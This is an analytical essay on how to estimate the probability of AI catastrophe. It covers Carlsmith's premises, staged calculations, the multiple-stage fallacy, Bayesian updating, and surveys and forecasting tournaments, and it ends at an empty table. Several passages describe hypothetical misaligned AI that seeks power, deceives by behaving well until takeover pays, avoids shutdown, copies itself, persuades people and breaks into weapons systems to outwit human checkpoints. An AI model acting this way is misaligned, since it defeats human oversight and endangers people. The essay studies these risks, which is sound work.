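The vertical bar means "given that", so P(B | A) is the probability of B in the cases where A has happened. Suppose a traveller's first flight is late one time in five. She misses her connection half the time when the first flight is late, but only one time in 40 when it is on time. The chance that the first flight is late and she misses the connection is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent. Over all her trips she misses 12 percent of connections. Multiplying 0.2 by that overall rate instead would give 2.4 percent, less than a quarter of the right answer.

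The chain rule is a theorem, so any reasonable objection to multiplying the steps' probabilities has to be that the probabilities are wrong or that catastrophe doesn't require every step on the list.

### Two published calculations

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contains the best-known calculation of this kind. It has six premises about the period up to 2070. They concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

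| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable. | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
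| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the report in April 2021 with an estimate of about 5 percent. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by accidentally deployed systems. In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He had already warned that the numbers were unstable, since trying low and high figures for the premises gave results from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

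In an online discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one reader objected that a 5 percent chance of disaster means being 95 percent confident that there won't be one, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". In the same discussion, Carlsmith accepted that dividing a claim into stages can mislead, but pointed out that leaving it whole can hide how many things it requires. As a partial check, he compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He also restated it in terms of avoiding disaster. He didn't think these checks did much to remove bias, because he was already used to thinking in the original six premises.

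In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways humanity might escape disaster from misaligned AI and estimated how likely each was if the earlier ones had failed. Catastrophe requires all five to fail. The last column of the table shows the effect of moderately more pessimistic figures.

| Way of escaping | Chance that it fails, in his estimate | More pessimistic figure |
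|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training methods make them safe. | 30% | 50% |
| Better methods make them safe. | 30% | 50% |
| People see an AI attempt something terrible, and shut such systems down. | 40% | 60% |
| Even a superintelligence proves unable to defeat humanity. | 80% | 90% |
| All five fail | 2.6% | 12% |

No figure in the last column differs from his by more than 20 percentage points, yet the result is nearly five times as high. Someone who is slightly too optimistic at several stages can therefore be far too optimistic overall, and the same applies to pessimism.

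Another of his posts, *The Basic Case For Doom*, gives a further reason for caution. There he divided the question into four steps and estimated the risk at about 6 percent, counting only superintelligence that arrives within a decade. The five-stage version gives 2.6 percent, although he told Harms that its first stage covers any time until the very distant future. The two figures are inconsistent, because a longer period can't carry a lower risk. He may have changed his mind between posts, but much of the difference comes from how he divided up alignment. He gave alignment a 30 percent chance of failing when he treated it as a single step. When he split it into ordinary methods and better ones, he gave each a 30 percent chance of failing, so the chance that both fail came to 9 percent.

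### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes a person who lists many stages that must happen before some outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. This method can make almost any outcome look improbable, including outcomes that actually happen.

Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver named six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party convention, and gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance of passing each. Multiplying six 50 percent chances gives 1.6 percent, and Silver put Trump's chances at 2 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25 percent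 chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, put the chance at 75 percent. Trump won the nomination.

One surprising result doesn't prove that a low forecast was unreasonable, and Arbital accepts that a low estimate may have been fair in 2015. The clearer error is in the last two stages. A candidate who has survived four stages probably has much stronger support than Silver had assumed, so his chances at the fifth and sixth should have been well above 50 percent.

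The fallacy has three parts:

1. People don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They know they should, but imagining a surprise affects them less than seeing it.
2. People overlook other routes to the same outcome. Trump had enough delegates before the convention, so he never had to win a fight there.
3. People prefer moderate probabilities. The markets' 75 percent corresponds to roughly an 80 percent chance of getting enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of winning at the convention after that. Before the event, two such figures in a row might have sounded overconfident.

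Someone who wants a low probability will also be tempted to list more stages. Yudkowsky concluded that people should abandon the method.

Harms finds all three parts in the five-stage calculation. In *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, he objects especially to the suggestion that we take "the outside view on each step", judging each one by general experience instead of by its details. He illustrates the problem by dividing the next hundred years into a hundred stages. Humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. For a distant year such as 2093, about which nobody knows much, a 99 percent chance of survival seems a modest estimate. But multiplying a hundred factors of 0.99 gives only a 37 percent chance of surviving the century, so the same method now gives a 63 percent chance of doom.

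Harms also names routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out:

- People might use an obedient superintelligence to do something horrific.
- A single hostile system might hold humanity to ransom even if nearly all the others were safe.
- People might lose control gradually, as they hand over more and more in order to keep up with competitors.

He adds that there are probably other routes nobody has thought of. Bentham's Bulldog had considered the first route on his list and gave it about an 8 percent chance, three times his 2.6 percent for misaligned AI. Quoting the 2.6 percent as his total estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe would therefore greatly understate it.

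Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it, saying he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier ways of escaping had failed. He added that people make the opposite error, the conjunction fallacy, when they forget to multiply the probabilities of everything an argument requires. He also thought the comparison with Trump was poor, because a candidate who has won several stages will probably win the rest, but he saw no such near-guarantee that misaligned AI would go on to kill everyone.

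He is right that the method isn't automatically wrong. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) makes a similar case in defence of a calculation Yudkowsky had criticised. Kaufman had estimated in stages how likely cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, was to work. He had no motive to add stages, because he wanted it to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up. He thinks that writing out the steps forces a forecaster to consider each one and helps against the planning fallacy, the tendency to make overoptimistic plans. Giving up the method, as Yudkowsky advises, would lose these benefits, and an estimate made in one go can be biased too.

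It is harder to judge whether Bentham's Bulldog adjusted his figures enough. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, the problem is probably harder than he expected, so better methods are less likely to solve it. He gives better methods a 70 percent chance of success, the same as he gave ordinary training. That could be right if he would otherwise have given them 90 percent, but it could also mean he barely adjusted.

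### Steps with a common cause

Suppose catastrophe requires three steps, and two kinds of world are equally likely. In an "easy" world, AI is easy to make safe and each step has a probability of 0.1. In a "hard" world, each step has a probability of 0.9. The steps are independent within either world.

Averaged over the two worlds, each step has a probability of 0.5. Somebody who multiplies these averages gets 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. The true figure is

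½ × 0.1³ + ½ × 0.9³ = 0.0005 + 0.3645 = 0.365.

The chain rule gives the same 36.5 percent with the right conditional probabilities. The first step has a probability of 0.5. If it happens, the world is nine times as likely to be hard as easy, so the second step has a probability of 0.82. If both happen, the third has a probability of about 0.89. The second and third probabilities follow from the first, though they may look alarmist beside it.

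The error grows with the number of steps. With ten steps instead of three, multiplying the averages gives about 0.1 percent, while the true figure is 17.4 percent.

Several of the disputed steps in the argument for AI catastrophe seem to have common causes. If AI capabilities rise in sudden jumps, safety methods are more likely to stop working without warning, and people will have less time to respond. Companies under intense pressure to compete are more likely both to use systems they don't fully trust and to ignore early signs of trouble. A forecaster who gave each of these steps a moderate probability without considering the others would underestimate the overall probability of catastrophe.

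An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. Carlsmith expects that serious failures would lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build much less nuclear power. A disaster costing a trillion dollars could show that AI is hard to control, but it could also frighten governments into making it easier to control afterwards. Partly for this reason, Carlsmith gives only a 40 percent chance that such a disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human power. So dependence between steps doesn't always raise the overall probability of catastrophe, and a forecaster has to judge whether the earlier steps make each later one more or less likely.

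### Is survival the long chain?

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks critics have the structure of the problem backwards. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model of a disaster conjunctive if the disaster requires several conditions together, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. In a conjunctive model, the disaster can't be more likely than its least likely condition, while in a disjunctive model it can't be less likely than its most likely one. Carlsmith's six premises form a conjunctive model, while Soares uses a disjunctive one.

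Soares thinks that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. Researchers have to find the dangerous problems and solve them in time. The company that builds the first very powerful system has to be able to tell a real solution from a false one. Competitors and governments have to give that company enough time to use the real solution. Failure at any of these points could be fatal.

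The result can reverse depending on whether catastrophe or survival requires the long chain of steps. If catastrophe requires five independent things to go wrong, each with an 80 percent chance, its probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If survival instead requires five independent things to go right, each with an 80 percent chance, the probability of survival is about 33 percent and the probability of catastrophe is about 67 percent.

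The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related complaint about Carlsmith's premises in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that the way Carlsmith divides the problem encourages readers to think about avoiding a catastrophe, when they should think about reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thinks this may have made Carlsmith's and his reviewers' estimates of the risk too low. The two questions can have quite different answers, because a world that has escaped disaster until 2070 may still be in danger in 2071.

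But a disjunctive argument can go wrong in the same way as a long chain, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues. If someone lists twenty independent routes to disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 5 percent chance, the total chance of disaster is 64 percent. If the right figure for each is 1 percent, the total is only 18 percent. People are reluctant to give a route a very low probability, just as they are reluctant to give a step a very high one, so long lists of routes tend to make the total too high and long chains of steps tend to make it too low.

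In an extreme example, one of Zoellner's commenters argued that AI could cause a mass extinction in dozens of independent ways, each with a chance of around 10 percent, so at least one is more than 99 percent likely. At 10 percent each, it takes 44 independent ways to pass 99 percent. The reply was that AI could also prevent a mass extinction in dozens of ways, and that nobody has reason to trust one person's list over another's. Neither list is much use unless someone shows that its items are independent and estimates their probabilities carefully.

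Common causes weaken the disjunctive argument as well. Suppose any one of three failures would be fatal, and each has a probability of 0.1 in the easy world and 0.9 in the hard one. Treating them as independent gives an 87.5 percent chance of catastrophe, but the true figure is 63.5 percent. Soares accepts that his requirements are connected in this way, mainly because they all depend on how competently people handle AI. He says that however many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. His pessimism therefore depends much more on that one judgement than on the length of his list.

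Some of the proposed routes are clearly not independent. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger argues that AI would quickly outperform humans at science because any one of several advantages, including speed and mathematical ability, would be enough. This makes the claim less vulnerable to doubts about any one advantage. But all of these routes would fail if nobody managed to build AI with general scientific ability.

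For other routes, making one less likely may make another more likely. An AI that reliably obeys its owner is less likely to seize power for itself, but more useful to an owner who wants to seize power. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a similar conflict between policies. Restricting the most capable models to governments and trusted companies may prevent some disasters but could concentrate power in a few hands, while wider access has the opposite risks. In such cases, treating the routes as independent understates the danger. If two routes each have a 20 percent chance of leading to disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 20 percent if they always happen together, 36 percent if they are independent, and 40 percent if they never happen together.

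Not all of Soares's requirements are strictly necessary, either. A very good technical solution might save a company whose managers were careless, and strong international agreements might buy enough time to make up for slow research. In the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues, any one of several different developments would be enough to save humanity. The most realistic models therefore mix the two structures, so that a disaster might happen, for example, if both A and B are true, or if C is true.

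A calculation in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how much such a mixture can matter. One of its illustrative scenarios has four component probabilities of 0.95, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, and a total risk of 73 percent, close to the 70 percent estimate of the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. If all four steps were necessary, the total would be only 49 percent. It comes to 73 percent if the first two are both necessary but either of the last two is then enough:

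0.95 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.73.

The component figures are illustrations, since no expert had supplied estimates for them.

### Do more steps give people more chances to intervene?

A long path to catastrophe might also be reassuring because people could step in at many points along it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, assembled this "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" from remarks by several sceptics. Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful "Doomsday Computer" is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips until the whole economy was automated, which is a long way off. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and would turn the computers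 off.

In the version that Swoboda and colleagues set out, a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it needs, automated the economy, gave it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failed to shut it down. People could intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they would be able to prevent the catastrophe.

If people had an independent 30 percent chance of stopping the danger at each of the five checkpoints, they would stop it 83 percent of the time. But Swoboda and colleagues argue that the four checkpoints after a superintelligence is built would be much weaker than they look. The system could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into weapons systems and copy itself to many places before anybody tried to switch it off. All four checkpoints could therefore fail for the same reason, that the system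 outwits people.

To add this to the calculation, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the system can outwit people completely, in which case the last four checkpoints all fail. Otherwise each of the four works 60 percent of the time, so its average chance of working is still 30 percent. People would now stop the danger only 64 percent of the time.

Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence, but they think it requires people to recognise the danger and agree to stop. AI models can gain new abilities unexpectedly, and companies that profit from them have reasons to play down the risks. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined.

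These objections are strongest against a machine that is already vastly superhuman. People might have many more opportunities to correct failures while AI systems are only somewhat more capable than people at some tasks. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that failures would become more severe, with systems stealing money or taking over infrastructure, and that people would contain and correct them. As a small example of such a correction, OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after a security incident. But Carlsmith also describes ways that correction could fail. Safer methods might cost so much that careful companies fall behind careless ones. A system might also behave well for years after its release, until other events made seizing power worth the risk.

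The argument from checkpoints is therefore a good reason to reject the view that catastrophe is nearly certain, but it doesn't show that people will use their opportunities to intervene. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises already allow for warnings and corrections, as does the fourth stage of Bentham's Bulldog's calculation. Multiplying the probabilities in either chain and then lowering the result because people might intervene would count the same reason twice.

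### Uncertain probabilities

Everyone who makes these estimates is very unsure of the numbers. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates argues that this uncertainty makes a low risk more likely. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probabilities of six steps much like Carlsmith's, assuming that people invent AGI. The average answers multiply to 18.7 percent. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six. About half of the results were below 3 percent. Their geometric mean, an average that gives great weight to very small numbers, was 1.6 percent.

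The results lean towards low numbers because the answers are multiplied, so a high one can't make up for a low one. If five steps each have a probability of 90 percent and the sixth has 1 percent, the total is below 1 percent, and raising the other five to 100 percent would only bring it up to 1 percent. Bates adapted the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. An average can mislead there too. If a coin toss had decided whether the universe contains ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but finding none would not be surprising.

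Bates is right that the spread of possible risks matters. About 5 percent of his simulated results showed a risk of 50 percent or higher, and the best preparations for such a world differ from those for a world where the risk is 1 percent. He sensibly recommends spending more to find out which kind of world we live in.

But his figure of 1.6 percent is a poor estimate of how likely catastrophe is. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 36 percent. The geometric mean is 6 percent. But among a hundred planets, half with each level of risk, we should expect 18 or 19 catastrophes, so the probability for a planet picked at random is the ordinary average, 18.5 percent. Bates says that a simple average of his simulated risks gives perhaps around 15 percent. In the comments on the forum version of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an employee of the foundation behind the contest asked whether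 a geometric mean over possible worlds could be a probability in any sense. Another reader answered that a related average often works well for combining the forecasts of equally good forecasters. That is a reasonable way to settle a disagreement between people, but averaging over worlds that might be real is a different task.

Randomly mixing people's answers creates another problem. Suppose there are only two people, an optimist who gives each of three steps a probability of 0.1 and a pessimist who gives each 0.9. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.1 percent and 72.9 percent, which average 36.5 percent. If a computer instead picks the answer for each step from either person at random, the results average only 12.5 percent, and half of them fall below 1 percent. Most of the results combine the two people's answers into a position that neither holds. Bates admits that his method is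 "incredibly brittle" when the answers for different steps are connected in this way.

### When the number of steps is evidence

Additional steps make a prediction less likely when each one adds something that could fail separately. The claim that an AI will pretend to be friendly, design a virus and kill everyone by 2035 is much less likely than the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe at some point, because the first can be false in many ways that leave the second true. Zoellner is right to distrust detailed stories of that kind. But a low probability for one story doesn't imply a low probability of catastrophe, which could happen in other ways.

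Dividing an event into more steps, by contrast, doesn't make it less likely. A commuter's journey to work might have twenty steps, from waking up to finding the office unlocked. If each step had an independent 95 percent chance of success, the commuter would arrive only 36 percent of the time. A commuter who actually arrives 99 days in 100 must have an average chance of about 99.95 percent at each step, even if that figure looks overconfident. Similarly, if someone thinks alignment has a 30 percent chance of failing and divides that failure into two steps, the probabilities of the steps must still multiply to 30 percent, as 50 and 60 percent do.

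For AI, some steps do seem fairly separate. Whether anyone can build superintelligence is mostly a question about technology, and whether a permanent loss of human control would be a catastrophe is mostly a question about values, so it is reasonable to multiply their probabilities. Other steps are much more closely connected: whether ordinary training fails, whether better methods also fail, and whether people notice in time. A forecaster who lists these separately should expect the probability of each later step to depend on how the earlier ones turn out.

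One way to test an estimate is to make it both directly and in stages. When Bates asked respondents for the whole risk at once, their average answer was 23.2 percent, compared with 18.7 percent for the product of their estimates for each step. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least partly experts, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 percent. The product was about a fifth lower for the whole group and a quarter lower for the experts, either because people underestimated the later steps or because they had other routes to catastrophe in mind. They answered all the questions in one survey, so some may have tried to keep their answers consistent.

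A bias of that size can't explain the largest disagreements. Soares assigned probabilities to a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument and got a total of 77 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 5 percent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he says that his figures are probably a bit too low because of the multiple-stage fallacy, but that a gap this large must come from disagreement about AI itself. To reach 77 percent, the three premises must average about 92 percent each. Carlsmith gave the second only 35 percent and the third only 20 percent, because he thought developers might well manage to build safe systems, and that people might well contain the failures if they didn't.

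## How far should the argument raise one's estimate of the risk?

Most people who meet the three-step argument already have some idea, however vague, of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Bayes' rule describes how much new evidence should change such an estimate. It is simplest to state in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

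The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a doctor gives a patient a 10 percent chance of having an illness, the prior odds are 1 to 9. A test comes back positive for 80 percent of people with the illness and 20 percent of people without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4. This multiplies the odds by 4, giving 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. Statisticians call evidence with a ratio of 2, which doubles the odds, one bit of evidence.

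### One bit of evidence

In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Zoellner starts from 13 percent. This was the estimate on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2100. He gives all the short arguments for doom one bit between them. The calculation goes like this:

1. A probability of 13 percent is odds of 0.13/0.87, or 0.149.
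2. Doubling the odds gives 0.299.
3. Odds of 0.299 are a probability of 0.299/1.299, or 23 percent.

Zoellner's post gives the result as 30 percent, probably because he read the doubled odds of 0.30 as a probability. Getting from 13 to 30 percent would take about one and a half bits. The slip makes little difference to his point that a short argument can't turn a low estimate into a very high one.

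He makes even this update only by assuming that nobody betting on Manifold has heard the argument. Most people who bet on human extinction have surely heard it, so their 13 percent already reflects it, and adding another bit would count it twice. Someone who takes a starting estimate from well-informed people should therefore barely raise it on hearing the argument, but someone who had assumed that a clever machine would be kind should raise theirs much more, perhaps by several bits.

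It is also hard to say why a short argument should count as one bit of evidence rather than none. People can call almost any major technology powerful and not inherently good, including technologies that turned out well. If such an argument is as easy to make about harmless technologies as about deadly ones, its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Evidence about the argument's missing steps, such as how trained systems behave when nobody is monitoring them, could have a much larger ratio.

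Having many short arguments doesn't solve this. Ten independent arguments that each doubled the odds would raise 13 percent to more than 99 percent, but arguments about AI risk overlap heavily. A comment under *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives this overlap as a reason to ask readers for their overall probability after each argument, instead of for likelihood ratios that somebody might multiply together.

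### Where to start

One bit of evidence doubles the odds, which raises an estimate of 1 percent to about 2 percent, or an estimate of 50 percent to about 67 percent. A person's final estimate therefore depends far more on their starting estimate than on the argument.

Zoellner starts from expert opinion and says that anyone who departs from it should be able to explain why in a few words. His readers objected that the experts have no consensus, because their estimates are spread very widely around the median. They also doubted that he had the right experts in mind, since knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make somebody good at predicting how governments will respond to a dangerous one.

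Another possible starting point is the record of earlier technologies. Zoellner thinks technology and economic growth have, on average, led to less war and genocide. One reader replied that the worst atrocities of the twentieth century depended on railways, radio and automatic weapons. Another pointed out that past averages are a poor guide because a single enormous disaster could outweigh a long run of improvement. An average over technologies as different as speedboats and nuclear weapons is little help in judging either. A record of survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to record a technology that had killed everyone.

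People can also disagree about which historical record is relevant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project between people with opposite views of the danger. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. Both observations are true, and no rule determines which is the better guide to AI.

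One of Zoellner's readers preferred to start from 50 percent, because no species has ever designed something smarter than itself, so there are no relevant observations. This estimate has the same weakness as the counting arguments about AI goals, since it depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we list two outcomes, survival and doom, each gets a half. If we then split doom into extinction and permanent loss of control, each of the three outcomes gets a third, and the chance of doom rises to two thirds. The rule also gives absurd results when applied repeatedly. If ten unprecedented technologies each had a 50 percent chance of ending humanity, we would have less than one chance in a thousand of surviving all ten.

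Expert opinion is the least bad of these starting points, if we treat it as a wide range, because it at least reflects what informed people think of the other two.

### Who has the burden of proof?

The reader who started from 50 percent thought the arguments for survival were as incomplete as those for doom. He compared the debate to arguing, before anyone had invented the internal combustion engine, about whether people could survive driving a speedboat at ninety miles an hour. People often survive this and sometimes don't, depending on the engineering and the driver. In his view, only detailed work on particular designs and plans can improve on a guess.

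Someone answered that we should expect speedboats to be fairly safe, because manufacturers lose recommendations when their customers die and governments go after careless manufacturers. Similar pressures apply to AI, though they work best when accidents are small enough for people to learn from.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander criticised a related mistake in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (March 2023), a reply to the blog Marginal Revolution. The mistake is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a vast alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would have any idea what would happen, but it would be strange to conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

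Zoellner doesn't quite commit this fallacy, because he bases his low starting figure on what markets and surveys show. But the weakness of the arguments for doom can't be why his estimate is low. Weak arguments leave an estimate where it was, so someone who started at 50 percent and found every argument on both sides weak should still be at about 50 percent.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's project argued that the burden of proof falls on the people who are worried, because they predict a break with history. Nobody has built superintelligence, and no technology has yet wiped out humanity. Sceptics can point to this record, while worried people have to explain why the future will be different, which may be why their arguments have so many steps. Another commenter agreed with this explanation but said it didn't help the worried side, because long arguments about the future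 are usually wrong whatever the reason for their length. He thought the failure of such arguments to persuade skilled forecasters was strong evidence against them.

This is a fair point against high estimates, but history doesn't justify very low ones either. Most forecasters now expect machines that outperform people at nearly all mental work, which would be unprecedented. The prediction that life would go on much as before alongside such machines also needs support.

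### Why markets on extinction are poor evidence

Prediction markets work because people who spot a wrong price can make money by correcting it, but they can't do this when the bet is on extinction. Suppose a share that pays a dollar if AI wipes out humanity costs 13 cents. A trader who thinks the risk is 40 percent has no reason to buy it, because she would be dead by the time it paid. A share that pays a dollar if humanity survives until 2100 costs 87 cents, a return of about 0.2 percent a year, so someone who thinks the risk is lower than 13 percent has little reason to trade either.

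Zoellner's readers raised two further problems. Because the question closes so far in the future, traders who want a profit have to guess what other people will believe in a few years. The market might also change the outcome, since the risk would rise if a price of 1 percent persuaded everyone to stop working on safety.

Zoellner replied that people on Manifold aren't playing for real money, so most of them probably answer in good faith. That may be right, but it makes the market an opinion poll in which the keenest traders have the most influence. He also noted that markets and surveys give similar estimates, around 5 to 10 percent. This shows that the groups think alike, possibly because they have read the same things.

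### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. The researchers imagined machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. In 2023 the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent. Although 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

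Random groups of respondents also answered more direct questions, with medians of 5 or 10 percent depending on the wording. In one group of 1,321, 47 percent gave a chance of 10 percent or more that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In another group of 661, 51 percent gave a chance of 10 percent or more that the same outcome would happen because people could not control AI. The second figure should have been no higher than the first, since a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. The gap is small enough to be chance, but the answers about timing are more inconsistent. Researchers expected an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but didn't expect an even chance that they could do every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection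 of tasks.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median researcher gave every trait at least an even chance except taking actions to gain power. Many researchers evidently doubt that AI systems with goals different from ours would seek power, a claim the three-step argument leaves out.

Researchers' answers are more useful if they know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he had invited. Of these, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (His abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21 percent, which is hard to reconcile with this figure.) A third knew no more than the name of the alignment problem. The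 answers fell into two clusters, with some respondents seeing AI as a tool that people can always switch off and others seeing it as an agent that may resist control. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas.

This weakens the claim that expert opinion already takes the arguments into account. But people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so worry may lead to familiarity as well as result from it. Safety researchers made up only about a tenth of Field's sample, and he recruited most of them from a fellowship on the subject. The three-step argument is also far simpler than instrumental convergence, so a researcher may well have considered it without knowing any technical terms. Although so many respondents were unfamiliar with the literature, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic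 risks, while 43 percent thought people generally overstate those risks.

### Why skilled forecasters disagree

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-term questions) spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent and the median AI expert at 3 percent, according to figures quoted by Grace and colleagues. The organisers paid participants for persuading one another, but few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

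The specialists weren't a neutral sample, since about 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried others were. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, especially on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

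The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up in April and May 2023 with 11 worried people and 11 sceptics, who spent eight weeks reading and debating. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The final gap is a factor of about 200 in odds, or nearly eight bits, so the single bit Zoellner allows the short arguments would hardly narrow it.

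Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and both thought there was roughly a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their estimates were much closer for a broader range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, with a median of 40 percent in the worried group and 30 percent among the sceptics.

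The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, but said they would change their minds if AI systems showed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Even the best such test they found for the years up to 2030 would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average.

One way to choose between the groups is to compare their track records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that have since been resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. For example, they had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in 2025. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate,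 and accuracy was unrelated to people's views on existential risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a more worried group, three quarters of whom gave at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. Their forecasts for tests related to AI research in 2025 were mostly right. These results are a reason to trust worried people more about how fast AI will improve, but they don't show who is right about what very capable systems will do.

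Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how people are asked to express them. In a survey of the public linked to the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The examples shown with the questions may have contributed to the difference. An employee of the Institute thought the effect would be weaker among forecasters and experts, who have firmer views and more practice with numbers, but the study hadn't tested them.

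### Newer estimates

Two studies from 2026 show how much estimates of the risk depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June about the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. Their threshold was far lower. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), an event could count as a catastrophe if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or had intangible effects on the scale of a civilisation.

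| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
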